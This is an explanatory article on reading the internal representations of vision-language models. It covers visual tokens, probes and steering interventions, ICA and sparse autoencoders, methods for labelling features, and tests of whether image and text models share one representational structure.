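# Reading and checking the internal representations of multimodal AI models

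## How a multimodal model represents what it sees

A multimodal AI model takes in text together with other kinds of data, such as images, sound, video or sensor readings. It turns all of these into lists of numbers, called representations or activations, and computes on those. Someone who stops a model halfway through describing a photograph finds thousands of decimals for each small piece of the picture, with nothing to mark which ones stand for "dog". Researchers want to read these numbers because the model's written answer, though easy to read, may be wrong and may leave out what it depended on.

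Most of the research concerns vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the usual design into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors (fixed-length lists of numbers), a language model that generates text, and a mechanism that connects the two.

### From photograph to answer

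A multimodal model might be given a photograph of a dog on a lawn and the question "What animal is this?" Software first resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 16 rows of 16 squares, making 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels each. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used this layout to compare model designs. At this point each patch is 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels.

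The patches go into the vision encoder, which is usually a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every patch take in a weighted mix of information from all the others, so the vector for a bit of brown fur ends up carrying information about the animal around it. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) denotes the encoder's output for patch $i$ by $v_i$.

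A language model cannot take $v_i$ directly, because it works with vectors of a different length. It breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each token in a table; that vector is the token's embedding. A small network, the projector, converts the encoder's output to the same format:

$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$$

The result, $p_i$, is a visual token. The software joins the visual tokens and the question's embeddings $e_1, e_2, \dots$ into one sequence, usually with the image first, and the language model processes the whole sequence as though every item were a word.

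At each position in the row, the language model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds an update to it. The vector's value at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and for a visual token it starts as $p_i$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, which should be "dog" in this example. The model then appends that token to the row and repeats the process to pick the next one.

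The projector can be much smaller than the models it connects. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an existing vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion, and trained only a projector of 50 million. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about images from many academic subjects, and 42.3% without the images.

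Real models differ from this outline in ways that matter for reading them. A visual token often covers several patches. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of encoder outputs into one token. In the larger and smaller models of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the block is three by three, so an image of 72 patches becomes 8 tokens. Image information can also enter the language model by routes other than $p_i$. *Counting Circuits* (2026) explains that Qwen3-VL also adds features from several depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

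Some models have no vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 multiplies raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels by a single matrix, adds information about position, and passes the result to the language model. Such models have no $v_i$ to inspect, and they recognise a dog in the residual stream, alongside the rest of their processing. They are still the minority. When Brown and colleagues trained both designs from scratch with equal total computation, the encoder-free models did worse on questions about images, even with as many extra parameters as the encoder would have had.

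### What the training loss scores

Training adjusts a network's parameters so as to lower a number called the loss. In the simplest recipe, the one that Krojer and colleagues use, the data are images with captions, and the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log P(c_1 \mid x, s) + \log P(c_2 \mid x, s, c_1) + \dots + \log P(c_K \mid x, s, c_1, \dots, c_{K-1})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $s$ is the instruction (e.g. "describe this image"), and $c_1$ to $c_K$ are the caption tokens. Each term measures how well the model predicts one caption token from the image, the instruction and the preceding caption tokens. The loss has no terms for the instruction tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss, compared with 2.30 at a probability of 0.1.

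In this formula, the visual tokens affect the loss only by making the caption more or less probable, so training changes them only through that effect. If two projectors produced completely different vectors from the same photograph, but the language model assigned the same probabilities to every caption, the loss would be identical. A projector therefore has to produce vectors that the language model can use, whether or not a person can read them.

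Whether visual tokens come out resembling words anyway is something to measure, and the usual measure is cosine similarity. It compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

For $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$, the numerator is $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. Vectors that point the same way, such as $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$, score 1, vectors at right angles, such as $(3, 4)$ and $(-4, 3)$, score 0, and vectors that point in opposite directions score −1. Real representations have thousands of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

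Lee and colleagues compared each visual token entering GLM-5.2 with every word embedding in the model's vocabulary and kept the highest similarity. The average was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length, so by this test the visual tokens were no more like words than noise was. The system could still answer questions about images. Comparing tokens with isolated word embeddings is a narrow test, because a vector can represent a dog without being close to the embedding of the word "dog". The similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 at the last layer. In the same analysis, however, individual image and text tokens still formed two largely separate groups, so the similarity of the averages can be misleading.

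Developers can add a loss on the visual tokens. *DV-SFT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for pictures of documents, using the word printed in a patch as the target for that patch's visual token. Only 7% to 31% of visual tokens received a label, depending on the dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score across four outside benchmarks was slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 81.85% compared with 81.71%. Labels are harder to find for most photographs, because they contain no printed words and there is no agreed label for a patch of lawn, for example.

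### Why the order of image and question matters

Language models generate text from left to right, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) writes out this rule, known as causal masking. Position $i$ gives position $j$ an attention score computed from their two vectors if $j \le i$, and a score of minus infinity otherwise. Exponentiating the scores then turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, so no information passes from a later position to an earlier one at any layer.

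The visual tokens therefore cannot depend on the question when the image comes before it. For the dog photograph, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at each visual position is the same whether the user then asks about the animal, the weather or the type of grass. The model can only do question-specific computation afterwards, at the text positions.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the position of a question affects how Qwen3-VL represents an image. When the question already came before the image, adding a second copy after it did not change the image representations (cosine similarity 1.000). Placing the question before the image did change them. Their similarity to the representations of the image shown alone averaged 0.86, and fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. With the question only after the image, the average was 0.91, and the difference from 1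 came from a fixed system message before the image.

Four of the five models that Abhinandan and colleagues tested did worse when the question came before the image, even though the question could then shape how they processed the image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% on NaturalBench, a benchmark of deliberately tricky image questions, with the question first and 35.1% with the question last. Most model makers recommend putting the image first, so models usually process the image without influence from the question. A researcher can then use one reading of the visual tokens for every question about that image.

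The rule has exceptions. Gemma 3 allows attention in both directions among the tokens of one image, but those tokens still cannot attend to a question placed after the image. PaliGemma, an earlier Google model, allows two-way attention across the entire input, including the prompt (*From Drop-off to Recovery*, 2026), so its visual tokens can vary with the question.

### Models that match images to captions

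An older design, CLIP, does not generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder produces a single vector for its whole input, and the image and text vectors have the same length.

Contrastive training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, giving $N \times N$ scores. The loss falls when the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs score low. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs in batches of 32,768, so each batch had over a billion mismatched pairs. A model trained this way can classify a photograph without further training. It encodes captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then chooses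 the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

CLIP's loss applies to the image representation itself. It penalizes an image vector that is not near its caption's vector, so the two are trained to be comparable. In a caption-trained VLM, the same comparison relies on the hypothesis that training happened to make them comparable.

Many VLMs use a contrastively trained network as their vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied open VLM, uses CLIP's, and Qwen3-VL uses SigLIP 2. This does not make their visual tokens readable, because contrastive training constrains one summary vector for the whole image, whereas the VLM takes the separate patch vectors and passes them through a projector. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) added further losses to improve the patch vectors. For one of these losses, half the patches are hidden and the encoder is trained to predict their features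 from the rest.

A latent reasoning token is a vector that a model generates and feeds back to itself as an intermediate step instead of writing a word, as in *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025). A predictive world model learns to predict parts of its sensory input that it has not received, such as the next moment of a video. It often predicts representations of that input instead of pixels.

### Two kinds of evidence

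Researchers can test whether a visual token carries a piece of information, such as whether its patch belongs to a dog, by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts that property from the token's representation. Lee and colleagues found that the projector's output already contains information about which patches belong to the main object, before the language model processes it. Their probe, trained on that output to separate object patches from background patches, reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen object patch scored higher than a randomly chosen background patch 96% of the time.

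A probe cannot show that the language model uses the information it detects. The probe is a classifier added by the researcher, and it may pick up a pattern that no later layer depends on. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the representation while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

For each layer, Lee and colleagues computed the direction in which a change to the residual stream most raises the final score of the word "cat". They then ran GLM-5.2 on photographs of dogs and, at each dog's visual tokens, added a vector in that direction that was a fifth as long as the vectors already there. In at least 22 of 24 trials, the score for "cat" exceeded the score for "dog", and the written answers changed to match. A random direction of equal size flipped at most one trial in 24. Adding the "cat" vector to the words of the question instead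 flipped none. In 11 of 12 cases the altered model still reported the dog's colour correctly, which suggests that the edit changed the animal but not the rest of the description.

The same procedure failed on three smaller systems built from Qwen3 language models. It flipped at most one case in 12, at any strength, on photographs that those systems described correctly. Nobody could have distinguished these systems from GLM-5.2 by their answers alone. The reason for the failure is unclear, but the Qwen3 systems must use some information about the dog, since they name it. They most likely encode it along directions that this method does not find.

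Interventions that remove something call for the same caution. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the position where Qwen3-VL produces its answer to selected parts of the prompt. When the question came last, blocking it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking the image did not lower accuracy at all. The model may still have used the image, because the question's tokens come after the image and already contain information from it, which can reach the answer through them. A positive result from an intervention is therefore strong evidence that the model uses what was blocked, but a null result rules out only the route that the researcher blocked.

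### Contents, use and correctness

What a representation contains, whether the model uses it, and whether the output is right are separate questions. Probes and other reading methods address the first. Finding out whether the model uses the representation requires an intervention. Checking whether the output is right requires comparing it with the photograph and the scene in front of the camera, which are outside the network.

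Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. GLM-5.2 scores 42.3% on MMMU-Pro without any images, compared with 12.2% for random guessing, so a good share of its correct answers need no visual representation. An image can also affect a model's answers by making them worse. On a test that asks how the surface colours of two marked points compare, Lee and colleagues found that supplying the image lowered GLM-5.2's accuracy by 14.1 points, to 28.4%.

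## What visual representations contain that words do not name

Describing a visual token in words works well when the token mainly represents something with a common name, such as a dog. Much of what a photograph shows has no such name. For example, the token for one patch of lawn may encode a particular shade of green, the patch's position in the picture and the edge of a paw, none of which the label "grass" conveys.

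### Why words fit badly

Colour varies continuously, but each colour word covers a range of shades. An ordinary digital photograph has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, or about 16.8 million possible colours per pixel. A dandelion and a lemon differ in shade, but both are "yellow", and even "slightly orange yellow" describes more than one shade.

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed several VLMs 957 plain squares of colour and asked for the name of each one 100 times. The 21 terms that all the models used made up 67.7% of the answers. GLM4.1V answered "blue" for a wide range of shades that people name separately, while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". These results cover only the models' answers, and a model that calls two shades "blue" may still represent them differently.

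Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found evidence of finer representations in a text-only model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that its vectors for colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running around a circle and lightness along another dimension. When they moved a representation gradually from one value of a concept to another, the probabilities of the output words also changed gradually. The model's later layers therefore distinguished the points in between, although no single word names them. Visual tokens may or may not have the same geometry.

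Position is hard to name for a different reason. Two patches of the same lawn, one at the top left of the picture and one at the bottom right, are both "grass", but a model has to tell them apart to answer a question about what is beside a dog. Words like "left" depend on the reference point, since a patch to the left of the dog may be to the right of a tree. No single vocabulary item means an exact position such as "row 3, column 12".

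A vector can also hold several concepts at once. Suppose a model had only two numbers per token and had to represent "dog", "grass" and "yellow". It could give each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the others:

$$d_{\text{dog}} = (1,\ 0), \quad d_{\text{grass}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_{\text{yellow}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A patch containing both dog and grass would get the sum of the first two vectors, $(0.5,\ 0.87)$. Neither number means anything alone. The first is 0.5 because "dog" adds 1 and "grass" subtracts 0.5. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both "dog" and "grass", so a method that prints only the closest word has to drop one of them.

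In this arrangement, which researchers call superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. Superposition is a hypothesis about trained networks and a leading explanation for polysemanticity, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) defines as single neurons responding in several unrelated contexts. Interference is much milder in a real model than in the two-number example. With 4,096 numbers per token, as in Qwen3-VL-8B, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size (one divided by the square root of 4,096). A vector can then hold quite a few concepts, provided only a small share of all possible concepts are present at once.

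Finally, there is no list of what each direction in a network means, so an interpretation of a direction can't be checked the way the answer "dog" can be checked against a photograph. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, say this lack of reliable ground truth is why measures of interpretability are themselves hard to evaluate.

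A plausible label for a direction can be wrong. Directions are usually labelled by collecting the images that score highest on them and asking a person or a model what those images have in common. For one direction in a vision encoder, this gave the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) then added the same direction to the encoder's representation of a blank white image and prompted the vision-language model to describe the image. The description was of a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries, and it included no bird. Birds often sit on branches, so the top-scoring images could not show whether the direction represented birds or branches.

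Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 directions in each encoder where the two methods' labels differed most in how well they matched the active part of the image. In InternVL3's encoder, the top-image labels named an animal for 125 directions that the blank-image method described as background. Hiding the inactive parts of each image before labelling cut that number to 19. These 300 directions are the most extreme cases, so the error is probably rarer among directions in general.

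### Looking for structure before choosing labels

One response is to search without words and add labels only afterwards. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) did this with independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals.

The textbook use of ICA is to recover two voices from two microphones that have each recorded a different mixture of both. ICA assumes that every recording is a weighted sum of the original signals and searches for weights that undo the mixing. A sum of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so ICA looks for the weighted sums of the recordings whose distributions are least like a bell curve. In a VLM, each entry of a visual token's vector corresponds to a microphone, and each token corresponds to one moment of the recording.

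Kitano and colleagues took their photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. They kept the 74 object categories whose names appeared in at least 10 captions and sampled 10 photographs for each, 740 in all. They gave each photograph to three VLMs without any text and saved the residual stream at every visual token after every layer. This produced about 196,000 vectors per layer for Qwen3-VL-8B.

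For each layer $\ell$, they stacked these vectors into a matrix $H^{(\ell)}$, with one row per visual token. ICA first subtracts the average vector and rescales the data so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then finds the directions that are least like a bell curve. Both steps are linear, so the result has the form

$$S^{(\ell)} = \big(H^{(\ell)} - \bar{H}^{(\ell)}\big)\, A^{(\ell)}$$

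where $\bar{H}^{(\ell)}$ repeats the average vector in every row and $A^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights that ICA has found. Each column of $S^{(\ell)}$ gives every visual token's score on one component, or axis. The main analysis used 740 axes. Kitano and colleagues fitted every layer of every model separately, which makes 102 fits, so axis 12 in one layer has no particular connection with axis 12 in the next.

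To interpret an axis, they took the 100 visual tokens with the highest scores and traced them back to their regions of the photographs. COCO's outlines gave each token an object label, or "background" if it overlapped none of the 74 categories. Two criteria then sorted the axes:

- An axis is object-selective if more than half of its top 100 tokens have the same object category.
- An axis is position-selective if the positions of its top 100 tokens have a standard deviation smaller than the size of one token's region.

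The position criterion is strict. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, so the positions of the top tokens may vary by only about 4% of the image's width. The limit is about 6% for Gemma 3, which uses 256 tokens per image.

Qwen3-VL had axes for broccoli and for zebras, and others for the upper left and lower right of the picture. The share of axes that met each criterion changed with depth, in a different way for each model:

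| Model | Layers | Object-selective axes | Position-selective axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | Common in early layers, then fewer, and still few in deep layers | Increase with depth and are most common in deep layers |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | Common in early layers, fewer in the middle, more again in deep layers | Less common, with little change across layers |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Common in early layers, fewer in the middle, more again in deep layers | Less common, with little change across layers |

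The position axes are the best evidence here of content that a word-based method would miss. In Qwen's deep layers, many axes respond to a place in the picture regardless of what is there, while a word-based reading of the same tokens would mostly give the names of objects. The pattern for Qwen held when Kitano and colleagues used 74 or 265 axes instead of 740. With 74 axes, it also held across five random starting points, although individual axes could change between fits.

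The evidence on colour is much weaker. It consists of chosen examples, without a count or a selection criterion, and the two colour axes shown both respond to black, a colour that has a name. It is still unknown whether any axis follows a shade that has no name.

When the number of object-selective axes falls, the model may still encode the objects across several axes, none of which passes the test alone. An axis can also pass too easily, because its top 100 tokens need not come from different photographs. An axis that picked out a single picture of a zebra would count as selective for zebras. The top 100 are only about 0.05% of Qwen's tokens, and an axis may behave differently on the rest. Kitano and colleagues did not test whether the models use any of these axes.

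### Sparse autoencoders

ICA cannot find more axes than the vector has dimensions, which is a problem if the network stores more concepts than that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a small network that rewrites a representation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, often with many more directions than $x$ has entries. In the standard form that Klotz and colleagues describe, it works in two steps:

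$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The encoder computes $z$, a list with one number for each direction in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its number and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. A feature is a direction together with its number, and it is active when that number is above zero.

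Training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes feature activity, which encourages the SAE to rebuild $x$ from a few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the largest $K$ entries of $z$.

The two-number example shows what the second term does. Take the vector for dog plus grass, $(0.5,\ 0.87)$, with $b = 0$ and a dictionary that already contains the three directions. Setting dog and grass to 1 and yellow to 0 reproduces the vector, and the activity adds up to 2. Setting dog and grass to 1.5 and yellow to 0.5 reproduces it equally well, but the activity adds up to 3.5. The penalty therefore favours the first answer, which is correct. Setting yellow to −1 and the other two to 0 would also reproduce the vector, with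 even less total activity in absolute terms, and is ruled out only because ReLU does not allow negative numbers. An SAE's answer thus depends partly on its design assumptions, and a good reconstruction cannot confirm that those assumptions are right.

Chiaburu and colleagues found that SAEs that reconstruct vectors well often have features that are hard to understand. They trained SAEs on the patch vectors of three vision encoders, in 27 combinations of SAE type, encoder and dataset. The SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the vectors. To test how understandable the features were, the researchers had a language model read captions of image regions along with a feature's activity in each region, and guess what the feature stood for. The model then used this guess to predict the feature's activity in other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged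 from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect.

Part of the shortfall may come from the test. The language model was given captions instead of pictures, and Chiaburu and colleagues note that captioning discards visual information. A feature that responded to exactly one shade of yellow would score badly if the captions described it only as "yellow".

Klotz and colleagues avoided captions by comparing features with attributes that people had marked in bird photographs, such as belly pattern. An SAE might split one attribute across several features, representing "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. But even groups of up to three features recovered the attributes less well than probes trained directly on the same image vectors, so some of the information in the vectors did not show up as separate features.

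They also edited images to change one attribute, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as expected. For one common type of SAE, larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better but responded less reliably to these edits. Some of the extra matches were probably coincidences, since a larger dictionary has more features to choose from.

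Continuous properties cause a further problem. In text-only Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs break a smooth range of values into overlapping pieces. Among the features for calendar years, some followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed the decade. Someone looking at one feature alone could easily give it a misleading name, because the whole range appears only when the features are viewed as a group.

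### How SAE features get their names

Training an SAE produces numbered features, and a person or a model then has to work out what each one responds to. In one of Chiaburu and colleagues' SAEs, for example, feature 2174 responds to branches and feature 9948 to water. If a model can process text and images with the same features, a quicker method is to name each feature after the words that activate it most. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes doing this with a list of 98,619 words. The names always come from the list, even if it has no good word for a feature.

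Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, used whole phrases to describe features in a system called LanSE. They trained 250 sparse networks, 200 of them SAEs, on combined vectors for images and their captions. Each network had 15,000 features, which gave 3.75 million candidates. For each candidate, they collected images and captions that strongly activated it and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to state one visual pattern they all shared. They kept only the 5,309 features, about one in 700, whose descriptions fitted more than 80% of the time.

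LanSE's headline result is 93.2% agreement with human annotators, which is how often four people said that a feature's description matched an image that had activated the feature. Each person judged 2,790 such pairs. The figure does not count images that fit the description but did not activate the feature, so a feature named "dogs in outdoor environments" could miss most outdoor dogs and still get a perfect score.

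Vague descriptions also raise the score. One LanSE feature is named "Everyday objects and scenes depicted in the images", which is true of almost any photograph. Five of the six annotators the paper thanks by name are also among its authors. Two radiologists judged a version of LanSE trained on chest X-rays, and agreement was 74%.

The selection matters more for the question of unnamed content, because a feature that responded cleanly to a texture or shade with no name would probably have received a poor description, and the 80% filter would have removed it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that LanSE covers only patterns that people can describe in language. Its success rate shows that thousands of visual features have usable names, but not what share of all features do.

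Ferrando and colleagues used a stricter test, giving each description to an image generator and checking whether the resulting pictures activated the feature more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3's encoder, descriptions based on top images reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, and descriptions from the blank-image method reached 0.68. Combining the two methods, by adding the feature's direction while the model processed the top images, raised the AUC to 0.84. If a description fails this test, it may be wrong, or the feature may respond to something the description does not capture.

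### Shapes without names

Researchers can sometimes compare representations directly, without naming what they contain. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated random squiggles that have no name in any language. They showed a VLM one squiggle in a first picture and four in a second, and asked which of the four was the same. Qwen3-VL-2B answered correctly 29.0% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the model's internal vectors for the squiggles and chose the candidate most similar to the original. This method was correct 74.2% of the time at the layer where it worked best.

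For familiar shapes such as stars and circles, the same comparison was always correct, and the model's own answers were 97.3% correct when it could reason in words first. The vectors thus captured the squiggles' shapes precisely enough to tell most of them apart, but the model rarely reported the match. Decoding the vectors into words did not help. For example, the logit lens, which reads a representation as if it were the model's final output, returned "legs" for a token from one squiggle.

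Shahgir and colleagues next taught the model to call the squiggles by ordinary nouns, such as "cup" and "anchor". Its accuracy on the matching task rose to 86.0%, and it reached 62.8% with random strings of characters as names. The names gave the model something to compare even though they didn't describe the shapes. When the researchers instead trained it on matching without names, it scored 98.7% on squiggles it had never seen and up to 99.4% on mazes, which it had not trained on.

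A model can therefore use a shape by naming it, but it can also learn to use the shape without a name. Someone inspecting the model can easily locate the image tokens that hold a squiggle, and can usually tell whether two squiggles match by comparing their vectors. Describing the shape in words is harder, because an accurate description would be about as long as a list of the points along the curve.

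## Whether image and text representations share one structure

Translating visual representations into language would be easier if models organised images and text in the same way. Two models can use different numbers and still share an organisation, just as two maps of a city can agree when only one has north at the top. If representations of dog photographs lie close to those of wolf photographs and far from those of lorry photographs, and representations of captions about these things follow the same pattern, translation only requires finding how one set of representations is rotated relative to the other.

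*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks' representations are converging on one structure as the networks grow larger and more capable, even if one network has seen only images and another only text. It proposes that photographs and captions are both partial records of the same world, and that a model that gets good enough at predicting either ends up representing that world's statistics. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

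Huh and colleagues proved that, in an idealised world where every observation fully determines the event behind it, certain contrastive models learn the same similarities from pictures as from sentences. Real captions fall well short of this condition. The researchers doubted that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

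### Counting shared neighbours

The usual test of the hypothesis takes $n$ images with their captions. A vision model represents the images and a language model represents the captions. For each pair $i$, let $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$ be the $k$ other pairs whose images lie closest to image $i$, and let $N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)$ be the $k$ whose captions lie closest to caption $i$. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

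$$m_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\big|N_k^{\text{img}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)\big|}{k}$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and the nearest neighbours of pair $a$ are $\{b, c\}$ by image and $\{c, d\}$ by caption. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so $a$ scores 1/2. If both models organised the items identically, every pair would score 1. The models don't need to use the same coordinates, because the measure depends only on which items are close to each other.

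Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and $k = 10$. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models, and more detailed captions also raised the overlap. But the highest score was only about 0.16, and they left open whether the gap between that and full overlap was noise or a real difference.

### Why a small collection flatters the score

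In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more candidate neighbours. They compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, with the language model OpenLLaMA. They still looked up neighbours for the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, but searched a gallery of up to 15 million pairs.

| Gallery | Overlap at $k=1$ | Overlap at $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
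| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

On average, an image and its caption share between one and two of their ten neighbours with the small gallery, and less than 0.1 with the large one.

In a small gallery, the vision and language models may agree on neighbours only because there are few candidates. If the gallery contains only three photographs of cars, the other two will probably be neighbours of the first in both models, whatever each model represents about cars. Among millions of pairs, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both matches are sensible. When the gallery grew to a million pairs, the average similarity of an image to its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and for captions it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

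One objection is that a fixed $k$ makes the test harder as the gallery grows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the collapse at least partly to this, since the ten nearest items out of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues' own results support this, because the overlap stayed stable when they let $k$ grow to 1% of the gallery (150,000 neighbours out of 15 million). But with small $k$ on the enlarged galleries, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so models of the same modality can pass the harder test that image-text pairs fail.

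The score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than the 0.0000007 overlap expected between two random lists of ten from 15 million items. But models can score far above chance without agreeing on much. For example, two models might be able to tell cars from other things but not one car from another. If 1% of the gallery's items are cars, each model, given a car, would pick ten of the 150,000 cars at random. Their expected overlap would be 100 times the chance level, although they agree only on the category.

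### Stronger models and messier data

The hypothesis also predicts that overlap will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. On four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the trend line from the older models predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. With a gallery of a million pairs, the trend disappeared at $k = 10$ but returned when $k$ was 1% of the gallery.

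Poor captions may explain some of the weakening. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured how much 21 language models, including newer ones, overlapped with a vision model. They then correlated that overlap with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful, detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. They also used 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, so their result restores the trend only for coarse agreement.

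Researchers also disagree about measures that compare the whole arrangement instead of close neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even on unrelated data. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to estimate the score expected by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in the whole arrangement then disappeared, but the overlap between neighbours remained. Shi and colleagues found that the correction can itself remove the trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers, so they consider the question open.

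All these tests pair each image with one caption, but a photograph can have many captions and a caption can fit many photographs. Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 generated captions per image, or 12 generated images per caption, and the overlap fell. They attribute the drop partly to the measure. If only images are added, an image's nearest neighbours may all be other images for the same caption, while that caption's nearest neighbours must describe something else. The overlap stayed stable under a version of the measure that adapted the neighbourhood to the local density.

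Single captions also make comparisons between models unreliable, because each one mentions only part of a scene. When each scene had one caption in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026), a text encoder with 22 million parameters matched a vision model better than every 7-billion-parameter language model did. After a correction for the differences between captions of the same scene, the encoder fell behind the Pythia family of language models on a set of video clips.

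### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

To find out what image and text models do share, Koepke and colleagues had a model write long captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and correlates the two rankings. On this measure, image and text models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement that vision models had with each other. On another measure, which mostly reflects the few largest directions of variation, they reached 83% to 92%.

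Lengthening the captions raised the scores up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The scores then levelled off well below the vision models' agreement, so missing detail in the captions cannot fully explain the gap. RSA was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agreed on the weaker directions, so those directions were not just noise.

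One result fits the division into coarse and fine less well. Within single classes, image-text agreement was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For class averages, it was also about 84% of the agreement between the least similar pair of vision models (0.79 compared with 0.94). The evidence that images and text agree less on fine detail therefore comes mainly from the neighbour counts and the weaker directions.

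### The case for a common structure

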